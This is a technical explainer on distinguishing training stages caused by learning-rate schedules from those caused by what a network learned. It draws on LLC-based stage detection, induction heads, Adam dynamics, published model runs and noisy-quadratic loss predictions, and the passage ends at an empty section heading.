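# How to test whether a training stage comes from the learning-rate schedule or from what the network learned

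## Training stages, learning-rate schedules and the ways one can produce the other

Engineers train a neural network by feeding it batches of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, after each batch. The loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Each adjustment, or update, moves the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss, and the learning rate sets how far they move. In most runs the learning rate follows a schedule, which usually starts low, rises to a peak and then falls to near zero.

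In an invented run of 100,000 updates, the loss falls from 3.12 to 3.10 between updates 50,000 and 80,000, then drops to 2.95 over the next 5,000. The schedule also begins to lower the learning rate at update 80,000. That alone can reduce the loss, because smaller updates scatter the weights less, so the drop isn't enough to show that the network picked up a new skill. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) proves, for one idealised kind of loss landscape, that the expected loss at a constant learning rate is roughly the sum of a part that depends on how far training has come and a noise part proportional to the learning rate.

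The network may have learned something at update 80,000, the learning rate may have fallen, or both. The loss curve alone is not enough to tell which.

### Stages, markers and onsets

A training stage is a period of training that begins and ends at a plateau or a sharp change in some tracked quantity. This definition is deliberately minimal, so a stage begins at update 80,000 whatever caused the drop. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post accompanying a research paper on the subject, defines a stage more richly as a period whose patterns of change, organisation and function differ in kind from those of other periods. Researchers hope to find such differences, but including them in the definition would settle in advance whether a stage comes from the schedule or from what the network learned.

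A marker is a quantity that researchers measure to date a stage, such as accuracy on a test or the loss. A structural marker measures a specific internal mechanism. The onset is the point at which a marker starts to change, according to a rule the researcher fixed in advance. For example, the onset could be the first of three consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) at which the marker is more than three standard deviations above its average over the first 5,000 updates. Researchers need to fix the rule in advance because a rising curve has no natural starting point, and someone who picks one by eye while looking at the schedule can easily pick the update where the learning rate changed.

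### Finding boundaries with the local learning coefficient

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the paper behind that post, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for stages without first choosing a skill or mechanism to track. They marked stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss is around a set of weights, meaning how freely the weights can vary without raising it.

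The LLC, written λ, is defined at a minimum of the loss. The nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum form a region whose volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ as ε approaches zero. For a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, and halving ε halves the region. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is ½, and halving ε removes only about 29% of the region. A direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss adds nothing to λ, so a lower LLC means a more degenerate loss. Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC by starting a random sampler at a checkpoint, keeping it nearby, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The theory covers only minima, which checkpoints in mid-training seldom are, but their estimates were stable as long as they kept the sampler close enough to the checkpoint.

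They repeat the estimate at many checkpoints, fit a smooth curve through the results and compute its slope against the logarithm of training time. They place stage boundaries at plateaus, which are checkpoints where the slope is zero. A rise or fall can also pause without the slope reaching zero, so they also count a checkpoint as a plateau if the slope's magnitude is below a set tolerance and at a local minimum. The procedure gave five stages for a small language model.

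Hoogland and colleagues list the choices that affect the outcome: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to differentiate against time or its logarithm. The last choice matters less than it may seem to, because the slope against log t is t times the slope against t. On a given smooth curve, it changes which near-plateaus count but doesn't move the exact zeros. A more serious limitation for the present question is that the procedure ignores the learning rate, so it would count a plateau produced by the schedule as a boundary like any other.

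### Two senses of "phase transition"

The reason for looking at plateaus in the LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers models, neural networks among them, in which many settings of the weights give the same output. A Bayesian learner does not follow a path through the weights. It spreads probability over all of them, in a distribution called the posterior, and shifts that probability as data arrive. Most of it ends up in the region with the lowest free energy, which for n data samples is approximately

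$$\text{free energy} \approx n \cdot \text{loss} + \lambda \cdot \log n$$

When the number of samples n is small, the second term has a large effect, and the posterior favours simple regions with a low λ even if their loss is high. As n grows, the first term dominates. At some critical n, the posterior can move abruptly from one region to another, which is called a Bayesian phase transition.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to check the free-energy formula. The network compresses six input features into two dimensions and reconstructs them, and its solutions look like regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, and a higher LLC, 8.5. The formula predicts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 samples, and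 when they sampled from the posterior, they saw it between 600 and 700.

In a dynamical transition, the weights in a single training run stay near one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and later move near another without coming near a third in between. The loss curve typically shows two plateaus with a drop between them. Chen and colleagues state that dynamical and Bayesian transitions can each occur without the other. In their system, the switch from pentagon to hexagon was clear in the posterior but never appeared in ordinary training, perhaps because the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier. They do conjecture that each dynamical transition encountered in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two regions (the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis). Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they observed and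 was inconclusive for two.

The learning rate does not appear in the free-energy formula, so a schedule can affect only dynamical transitions. Finding a Bayesian antecedent for a stage is evidence that a large enough dataset favours the new solution, but it does not explain why the run reached that solution at update 80,000 rather than 40,000.

Even the dynamical definition fits large models only loosely. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* acknowledges that language model training is not well described as a path between isolated critical points, because the gradients never get close to zero. "Stage" is the safer word for such runs because it implies nothing about critical points.

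### Four schedules

The simplest schedule holds the learning rate constant, usually after a warmup, a short initial climb from near zero that guards against instability.

Cosine decay follows warmup with half a cosine wave. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the standard formula, for a run of T updates with a warmup of T_w:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi (t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)$$

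A one-cycle schedule raises the learning rate in one long stretch, then lowers it in another. Hoogland and colleagues used a linear version that peaks halfway through the run to train the second of their two models, a small transformer that learns to do regression.

A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of training, then quickly lowers it to or near zero in a final phase called the cooldown. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), warmup typically takes 1–5% of the updates and the decay the last 10–20%. Because the rate is constant during the stable phase, an engineer can copy the weights at any checkpoint in that phase and give the copy, called a cooldown branch, its own cooldown while the main run continues.

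The four schedules change the rate at very different times. The figures here are for a run of 100,000 updates with a peak rate of 0.001. Warmup lasts 2,000 updates, except in one-cycle, where the rate rises until halfway through the run. The decaying schedules end at a rate of zero, and the WSD cooldown is linear over the last 20,000 updates.

| Schedule | Rate at 25,000 | At 50,000 | At 75,000 | At 90,000 |
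|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| Cosine | 0.00087 | 0.00052 | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| One-cycle | 0.00050 | 0.00100 | 0.00050 | 0.00020 |
| WSD | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00050 |

A WSD schedule might most obviously produce a stage at the end of warmup or the start of the cooldown. Cosine and one-cycle schedules change the learning rate almost all the time, so nearly any stage coincides with some change in the rate, and this overlap is weak evidence that the schedule caused the stage.

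### Adam's update

The size of an update can depend on the internal state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, as well as on the learning rate. The best-known optimizer with such a state is Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g (the first moment estimate, m) and one of the squared gradient (the second moment estimate, v).

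$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both start at zero, which drags the early averages towards zero. If the gradients keep the same distribution, the expected value of v after t updates is the true mean square times (1 − β₂ᵗ), so dividing by that factor removes the bias. The same argument works for m. The weights θ then move by the ratio of the corrected estimates, with α as the learning rate and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

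$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t} \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Suppose the first gradient is 2 and Adam uses its default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Then m, the running average of the gradient, is 0.2, and v, the running average of its square, is 0.004. Bias correction raises them to 2 and 4, so the weight moves by α, the learning rate. Without correction, it would move about 3.2 times as far.

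Kingma and Ba show that Adam's learning rate, α, approximately bounds the size of each step, and that multiplying all gradients by a constant does not change the steps. Adam's steps shrink when the gradients become noisy relative to their mean, as they tend to near a minimum, so the steps can get smaller even while the learning rate is constant.

The average in v covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, while the average in m covers about ten. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes ten times smaller, m reflects the change within some 50 updates, but v still reflects the old, larger gradients, so the weight moves at about a tenth of its usual pace. It takes roughly 3,500 updates to return to half its usual pace. On a plot, this could look like a plateau followed by a recovery, even though the schedule hasn't changed.

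### Induction heads and the prefix-matching score

Many of the experiments on stages use induction heads as their test case. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, its attention heads gather information from earlier positions, weighted by a set of attention weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that complete repeated patterns. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for arbitrary tokens, so the head implements a small algorithm rather than storing a table of word pairs.

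The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about A into the position of B. The induction head can then attend to a position whose predecessor matches the current token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one attention layer is not enough because B and the second A initially share no information.

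Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the gap between these models' loss on the 50th token of a text and their lower loss on the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) to about 0.4, and a small bump appeared in the loss curve.

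The structural marker for all this is the prefix-matching score. The tester feeds the model N random tokens and then the same N again, so that no knowledge of language helps, and measures how much attention goes from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. In *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) the formula for one head is

$$PM = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{t,\,t-N+1}$$

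where a with subscripts t and j is the attention weight from position t to position j, N is 50, and the score is an average over 40 such sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. Three heads that Olsson and colleagues examined in a model of 13 billion parameters scored 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94.

A high score shows that a head attends to the right position, but not that it copies the token there. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore pairs the score with a measure of how much the head's output favours the correct token. Papers also use the score's name for different quantities. Hoogland and colleagues describe theirs as the attention from the second A back to the first A, not to the B after it, so onsets from the two versions are not interchangeable.

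### How a schedule and a stage can be related

When a training stage coincides with a change in the learning-rate schedule, observing the same run further rarely reveals the cause. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem. Disabling an induction head in a finished model shows that a behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it does not show that the circuit's formation produced the capability. Showing that requires intervening on the formation itself. For a training stage, the equivalent test is to change the schedule and see what happens to the stage's onset. There are five possible relations between the stage and the schedule, and all the numbers illustrating them are invented.

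The learning-rate schedule may have triggered the stage. In a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) run with a cooldown starting at update 80,000, a head's prefix-matching score stays at 0.02 until update 81,000, when it begins to climb. If the falling learning rate caused the climb, the climb should begin at about update 61,000 in a run whose cooldown starts at 60,000, and it should never happen in a run with no cooldown.

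The schedule may also have enabled the stage without determining when it began. Suppose an induction head can form only when the learning rate is at or below 0.0005 and a previous-token head is in place, and that the previous-token head forms at update 45,000. The induction head then starts to form as soon as both conditions are met. If the rate drops to 0.0005 at update 30,000, the onset comes at 45,000, and moving the drop earlier, to 20,000, makes no difference. Delaying the drop to 60,000 delays the onset to 60,000, and if the rate never drops, the induction head never forms.

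Some stages would occur under any reasonable schedule, and the schedule only changes when they start. For example, a stage might start at update 20,000 with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and at update 40,000 with a constant rate of 0.0005. The accumulated learning rate, the sum of the rates of all updates so far, is 20 at both points, which suggests that the weights had to move a certain distance and moved more slowly at the lower rate.

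A learning-rate cooldown can also reveal a skill the network learned earlier. Accuracy on three-digit addition stays at 10% until the cooldown at update 80,000, then jumps to 60%. Cooldowns started from updates 40,000 and 60,000 raise accuracy to 55% and 58%, but one started from update 20,000 leaves it at 10%. So the network acquired most of the skill between updates 20,000 and 40,000, and noise from the high learning rate hid it until the cooldown.

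Finally, the stage may be independent of the schedule, in which case its onset stays at the same update when the schedule changes. This can only hold over a limited range of schedules, since a network with a learning rate of zero learns nothing. A test can also seem to confirm independence only because the schedules barely differ before the onset. For example, an onset at update 12,000 under both the constant and the cosine schedules in the table above is very weak evidence, because the cosine rate at that point is still 97.5% of its peak.

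| Relation | If the rate falls earlier | If the rate never falls |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | Onset comes earlier by the same amount | No onset |
| Enabled | Onset comes earlier only if the other conditions already hold | No onset |
| Shifted | Onset comes later, if it had not already happened | Onset comes sooner, or at the same update if it preceded the fall |
| Revealed | Visible change comes earlier, provided the learning is already done | No visible change, though the learning has happened |
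| Independent | No change | No change |

Onsets also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. If three such runs have onsets at 19,400, 20,100 and 21,000 updates, a shift of 500 updates after a change of schedule could be due to the seed alone.

The loss drop in the opening example fits both the first and fourth rows of the table. Whether the cooldown triggered new learning or revealed old learning, the loss would stay nearly flat until the cooldown and would drop earlier if the cooldown came earlier. The two explanations differ in what the weights contained at update 79,000. If the learning was already done, a structural marker for the mechanism should have changed well before the cooldown, and averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints, which cancels much of the noise without further training, should produce much of the improvement. If the cooldown triggered the learning,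 the marker should still be flat at update 79,000, and averaging should reveal no new mechanism.

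## Checking a reported stage against the schedule it was trained under

The easiest test of a reported stage, which requires no further training, is to plot the stage boundaries on the same axis as everything the engineers changed during the run: the learning rate, the mix of training data, the context length (how many tokens the model reads at once) and the batch size. If nothing changed near a boundary, a change in the training setup probably didn't trigger it. If something did change, the plot shows which further experiment is needed.

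### Drawing the overlay

The values should come from configuration files or training logs where those exist, because written descriptions contain errors. *MiniLingua* (Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model for 13 European languages. It reports a learning rate of 0.00005 for the stable phase, chosen after small-scale tests, but gives rates of 0.0025 and later 0.0005 for the full run. The tests covered rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, so 0.00005 is probably a typo for 0.0005. An overlay drawn with 0.00005 would be too low by a factor of at least ten.

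When the batch size changes during training, the loss curve can look different plotted against updates than against tokens. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, trained a Japanese model of 8 billion parameters for 3,000,000 updates, then quadrupled the batch size and trained for another 500,000. The second phase accounts for 14% of the updates but 40% of the tokens. Plotted against updates, the loss curve could steepen at the start of the second phase only because each update covers four times as much text. A stage that appears on only one of the two plots may come from the change in batch size rather than from what the network learned.

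It also helps to decide in advance how close a boundary must be to a change to count as a match. Suppose a run of 100,000 updates contains four changes to the recipe, and a boundary within 2,000 updates of any of them counts. The matching windows cover 16% of the run, so that is the chance that a randomly placed boundary matches. With five such boundaries, the chance of at least one match is 58%. One match is therefore weak evidence, while three or four would be hard to attribute to chance.

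Cosine and one-cycle schedules have few distinct moments that a stage boundary could match, so the useful numbers are the learning rates at the start and end of each stage.

### A language model with no schedule

The overlay is easiest to apply to the five stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer language model with about 3 million parameters. They trained the model at a constant learning rate of 0.001, with no warmup or decay, using AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Every batch held 100 texts of 1,024 tokens from the same filtered collection, and the run made one pass over about 5 billion tokens.

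| Stage | Updates | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Began to use position; learned common short sequences |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed |
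| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

In the overlay, the learning rate, data source, context length and batch size are all flat lines, so no change in them can have triggered or revealed any of these stages. The stages also did not depend on one particular initialisation. Hoogland and colleagues compared five random seeds, and the first four stages appeared in every run. The fifth was less stable, and in three of the runs it split into two.

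The level of the rate could still matter, since the run dates the stages for only one learning rate.

Settings that stay constant during training can also introduce time scales. Adam's second moment estimate averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates, and the first boundary falls at update 900, about when the average first has that many updates to draw on. At the settings used here, AdamW's weight decay would take about 14,000 updates to halve a weight that received no gradient, and update 14,000 falls inside the fourth stage. These matches may well be coincidences, but overlaying the schedule alone would not show them.

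Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, and it reached the first boundary at the same point. Like the other model, it came closest to the token-pair statistics, and began to use position, at update 900. The two models shared their data and optimizer settings, so either could explain the shared timing. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer contributes to the plateau at that point. They cut its vocabulary from 50,000 tokens to 5,000, which makes individual token pairs much more frequent. Repeating the run with a different second-moment setting would test the optimizer explanation, and repeating it with a larger vocabulary would test the tokenizer explanation.

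### A schedule that peaks inside a stage

The second model from the same paper is harder to judge. It is a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that reads up to eight examples of a linear relationship and predicts the next output. Hoogland and colleagues trained it with Adam for 500,000 updates on a linear one-cycle schedule, with the learning rate peaking at 0.003 at update 250,000.

The starting and final learning rates aren't reported, so the figures below assume the defaults of PyTorch, the library that provides this scheduler. With those defaults, the rate starts at one twenty-fifth of its peak and ends close to zero.

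| Stage | Updates | Learning rate | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | 0.00012 to 0.00013 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| 2 | 1,000–40,000 | 0.00013 to 0.0006 | −2.21 | +149 |
| 3 | 40,000–126,000 | 0.0006 to 0.0016 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| 4 | 126,000–320,000 | 0.0016 up to 0.0030, then down to 0.0022 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| 5 | 320,000–500,000 | 0.0022 to 0 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

The fourth stage contains both the peak of the learning rate and the largest fall in the LLC, but this overlap is weak evidence that the high rate pushed the network into a more degenerate region. The stage lasts for 39% of the run, so an update picked at random would have a 39% chance of falling within it. The peak is also 70,000 updates away from the nearest stage boundary.

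Some simple versions of the schedule explanation don't fit these numbers. If the LLC followed the direction of the learning rate, it should have reversed when the rate did, at update 250,000, but the procedure found no boundary there. The LLC also rose during the first two stages and fell during the third, although the rate was climbing throughout. A threshold alone doesn't separate the falling stages from the rest either, because the LLC began to fall when the rate was about 0.0006 and stopped when it was about 0.0022.

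A more careful version is still possible. The network may have had to learn the task first, which it mostly did by update 40,000, and then needed a long period at a high learning rate to become simpler. In that case the schedule would have enabled the stage, in the sense used earlier. The fourth stage accounts for about 61% of the run's accumulated learning rate, so the weights could move unusually far during it.

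Some evidence counts against this version too. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply it bends around the current weights. Curvature began to fall at about update 20,000 but started rising again at about 120,000, when the learning rate was only halfway to its peak. If high rates drove the network towards flatter regions, the curvature should have kept falling. This isn't decisive, because the LLC and curvature measure different things, and a steep quadratic valley has the same LLC as a shallow one.

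The structural evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because the schedule may have caused the structural change. During the third and fourth stages, many weights in the model's final normalisation layer, which rescales activations before the output, shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. The weights shrank without weight decay, but the high learning rate could still have caused the shrinkage.

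An overlay should also include β₁, which controls the averaging in Adam's first moment estimate. By default, PyTorch's one-cycle scheduler lowers β₁ from 0.95 to 0.85 as the learning rate rises to its peak, then raises it again. Hoogland and colleagues list β₁ as 0.9, but if they left this default on, β₁ changed throughout the run and reached its minimum at update 250,000, when the learning rate peaked.

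The paper's appendices don't include the run needed to tell whether the stages come from the learning-rate schedule or from what the network learned. All five seeds of the regression model show the same five stages with very little variation, but this shows only that the stages are reproducible under this schedule.

One set of runs in the appendices used a different peak rate, 0.01. These models also saw a limited set of tasks and accidentally lacked one of the usual weight matrices. Hoogland and colleagues use them to show that models first learn to predict the average answer, regardless of the examples in the context, so the runs support the earliest stage. They provide no evidence about the fourth stage because the paper reports no LLC curve for them. A useful test would keep the 500,000 updates but move the peak to, for example, update 125,000. If the fall in the LLC ended much earlier,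 the schedule would be at least partly responsible.

### When several things change at once

Developers of larger models often save their best data for the end of training, when they also lower the learning rate. This makes it hard to tell how much of the resulting drop in loss comes from the data and how much from the schedule.

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026, *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*) trained a Tamil-first model with 2.5 billion parameters on a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. They changed three things at once when the decay began.

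| | Stable phase | Decay phase |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 82,970 | 12,398 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 after warmup | 0.0003 to 0.00003 |
| Context length | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Texts per batch | 128 | 64 |
| Datasets | 63 | 27 |
| Instruction data | None | 23% of tokens |

The training loss dropped at the join. The number of texts per batch halved as their length doubled, so each update still covered 524,288 tokens, and a change in batch size can't explain the drop. Kumaresan and colleagues decline to say how much the learning rate, the data and the context length each contributed, because their effects can't be separated using the loss curve.

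The timing makes it possible to partly separate the effect of the learning-rate decay from that of the new data and longer context. The data and context length changed in a single update, while the learning rate fell gradually and was still more than 99% of its peak after 100 updates of decay. If the noise part of the loss is proportional to the learning rate, it had shrunk by less than 1% by then. So any sudden change in the loss within those 100 updates must come almost entirely from the new data and longer context.

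The cause of the improvement during the rest of the decay is less clear. Between the thousandth update of this phase and the last, the loss on held-out text fell from 2.080 to 1.903. The data mix and context length no longer changed during that period, while the learning rate fell from 93% to 10% of its peak. The falling rate may explain much of the 0.177 improvement, but the model was also still adapting to the new mix and would have improved somewhat even at a constant rate. The held-out loss of 2.441 at the end of the stable phase was measured on a different set of texts, so it can't be directly compared with these losses.

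Aksenova and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in loss at the end of MiniLingua's training to better data. In the final 10% of the run, they raised the share of high-quality text to 30% and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero. The better text may well have lowered the loss, particularly if it was easier to predict, but the falling learning rate could have contributed too. They chose the data mix based on preliminary experiments. Such experiments can show which mix works best during a decay, but if every run lowers the rate in the same way, they can't show what the decay adds.

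Earlier in the same run, Aksenova and colleagues held the learning rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 updates, then cut it to 0.0005 because progress was slowing. The plateau prompted the cut, but a reader who saw the two side by side on an overlay could wrongly infer that the schedule had produced the plateau. Before interpreting such a match, it's worth checking whether the developers planned the change before the run or made it after looking at the loss curve.

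Liu and colleagues kept their changes further apart, using one data mix, one context length and one batch size for the first 6.3 trillion tokens of training. After warmup, they held the learning rate at 0.0003 in the main run of the 8-billion-parameter model. They periodically split off a cooldown branch, in which the rate fell to zero over 100,000 updates, or about 0.2 trillion tokens. The branches ended near 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. In each branch, scores on their benchmark suites rose quickly once the decay began, while the main run improved steadily.

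The three decays began at about 1.9, 4.0 and 6.1 trillion tokens, and the rise in the scores moved with them, so the stage was not independent of the schedule. Because the data mix stayed the same, the result also suggests that better data doesn't explain all of MiniLingua's drop. It doesn't show whether the decays triggered the improvement or revealed one that had already happened.

The second phase of that training, from 6.3 to about 10.5 trillion tokens, used more mathematics and code as well as the larger batches. Scores improved gradually for most of the phase, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall after about 10 trillion tokens. The gains were especially large on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The new data had been in the mix for almost 4 trillion tokens by then, so adding it can't explain the timing of the rise. It may still explain the size, because lowering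 the learning rate can reveal only what the model has learned from the data.

Separating the effects of several changes doesn't always require a run for every combination. To choose the data for their second phase, Liu and colleagues tested five possible changes to the mix with eight runs instead of the 32 that all combinations would need. Each run continued from the same checkpoint for 100,000 updates. This design can't distinguish the effect of one change from the combined effect of certain pairs of others, and they assumed the combined effects were small.

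The same approach would work for Agaram's three changes. A run with all three already exists, so three more runs, each with one change alone, would be enough. All four would have to report their loss on the same held-out text. The original decay took 17.6 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, so the extra runs would take roughly 53 hours, compared with about 148 hours for all of the original training. That is a lot for a team with a $5,000 pretraining budget, which may be why comparisons like this are rare.

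### Agreement across published models

Researchers often argue that a stage is real because it appears in many models. How well this rules out the schedule as the cause depends on whether the models were trained under different schedules.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, and were trained on two datasets. In all the models, the predictions passed through phases in which they followed the statistics of progressively longer word sequences. This is good evidence that the order of the phases doesn't depend on one architecture or dataset, but the study wasn't designed to vary the learning-rate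 schedule.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured how many directions a model's internal representations use. They found three phases in two families of public models, OLMo and Pythia. The representations first collapse into few directions, then expand into many, and finally keep the dominant directions while compressing the others. They call the initial collapse the "warmup" phase, which is easy to confuse with learning-rate warmup.

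The largest models in both studies come from Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI. In every Pythia model, the learning rate rises for the first 1% of 143,000 updates, then follows a cosine down to a tenth of its peak, so at any given update all the models are at the same fraction of their peak rate. If a phase begins at the same update in all of them, the cause could be the shared data, the shared schedule or something common to language models in general. The peak varies from 0.001 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Agreement across the suite is therefore some evidence that the exact level of the rate isn't critical, although the level changes with model size. OLMo's schedule also has a short warmup followed by a long decay, so adding OLMo to the comparison broadens the range of schedules only a little.

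The overlay can still exclude some explanations. Pythia's warmup ends at update 1,430, and at update 10,000 the rate is still about 99% of its peak, so the decay is a poor explanation for any phase that begins between those two points. It is a much better candidate for changes late in the run, when the rate is far below its peak.

*PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, adds 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, with nine new random seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed controls the initial weights and the order of the data. The training phases were highly consistent across seeds, so it's unlikely that an unusual batch or a lucky initialisation produced them. The new runs show how much variation between seeds to expect in these models, but they kept Pythia's schedule, so they can't show whether the phases depend on it.

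Agreement between models is most useful when their schedules differ. Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model at a constant learning rate, and it learned pairs of tokens first and longer sequences afterwards. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found a similar order in Pythia, whose learning rate rises and then decays, so the decay isn't necessary for that order. The comparison doesn't show whether the decay changes when each phase begins, because the models also differ in size, data, tokenizer and batch size.

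## Working out what the schedule alone would do to the loss

An overlay can show that the loss dropped when the learning rate changed, but not how large a drop to expect from that change. For that, a researcher needs a null prediction, which is the loss curve that the schedule would produce if the network formed no new structure. If the observed loss matches the prediction, the loss curve gives no reason to look for a new skill. If the observed loss falls well below the prediction, the schedule is probably not the whole explanation.

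Researchers can't directly isolate the schedule's effect on the loss in a real language model, because the model's representations, noise and schedule all change together, as *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) points out. They instead predict the effect using models too simple to form any structure, or formulas fitted to other training runs.

### SGD on a noisy quadratic

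The simplest useful model has one weight, θ, and a loss of ½hθ², where h is the curvature. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the most basic optimizer, subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient measured on the current batch. Because a batch is only a sample of the data, this measurement is the true gradient, hθ, plus random noise ε with variance σ²:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\varepsilon_t$$

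Each update pulls the weight towards the minimum at zero and adds fresh noise. Once the effect of the starting value has died away, the expected loss depends only on the variance V of the weight, which follows

$$V_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)^2\,V_t + \eta^2\sigma^2$$

The pull and the noise balance when V stops changing, which happens at V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). The expected loss is ½hV, so the loss settles above its minimum by

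$$\text{steady excess loss} = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta h)}$$

With σ² and h both equal to 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives an excess loss of about 0.026, and a rate of 0.01 gives 0.0025. After a sudden cut from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap between the excess loss and its new level shrinks by about 2% per update. The excess loss falls to 0.0057 after 100 updates and 0.0029 after 200. On a plot of 100,000 updates, this would look like a vertical drop, even though the model has a single weight and has learned nothing new.

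*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) derives the same result for any number of weights and includes the batch size, which divides σ². A tenfold larger batch therefore lowers the excess loss as much as a tenfold lower learning rate, to within a few percent, so a null prediction has to include both the batch size and the learning rate.

When ηh is small, the excess loss is close to ησ²/4 whatever the curvature h. But the curvature still determines how quickly the loss settles after the learning rate is cut. At a learning rate of 0.01, half the gap closes in about 34 updates if h is 1, but in about 3,500 if h is 0.01. A network has directions of many curvatures, so if only the schedule is at work, a sudden cut should produce a steep drop followed by a long tail. Someone who expected only the steep drop could mistake the tail for slow learning.

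The formula also requires ηh to be below 2. Above that, each update overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the loss grows. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports a related effect in language models. When warmup was extremely short, the loss consistently spiked and then reached a plateau near the end of warmup, because the learning rate had become too high for the steepest directions. A plateau at that point may therefore come from the schedule alone.

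Language models usually train with Adam rather than SGD. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified relative of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient. Its excess loss is about 0.31ησ, again proportional to the learning rate. They also trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, several times with the same warmup and stable phase but a different final learning rate, reached over the last 1,000 updates. For all but the lowest final rates, the final loss was close to 3.145 + 110η, where η is the final rate. Ending at 0.0003 rather than 0.0006 therefore lowered the loss by about 0.033. The best final rate was about 0.00005. Lower ones gave a slightly higher loss because the rate fell too fast for the weights to settle.

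The toy calculation's weakest assumption is that σ² is fixed. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that when SGD fits a regression in a single pass over the data, the noise in each direction grows with the curvature, and the overall size of the noise depends partly on the current excess loss. The size of the drop can therefore change during training, so a slope measured early in a run may not hold later.

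### A bound from convex optimization

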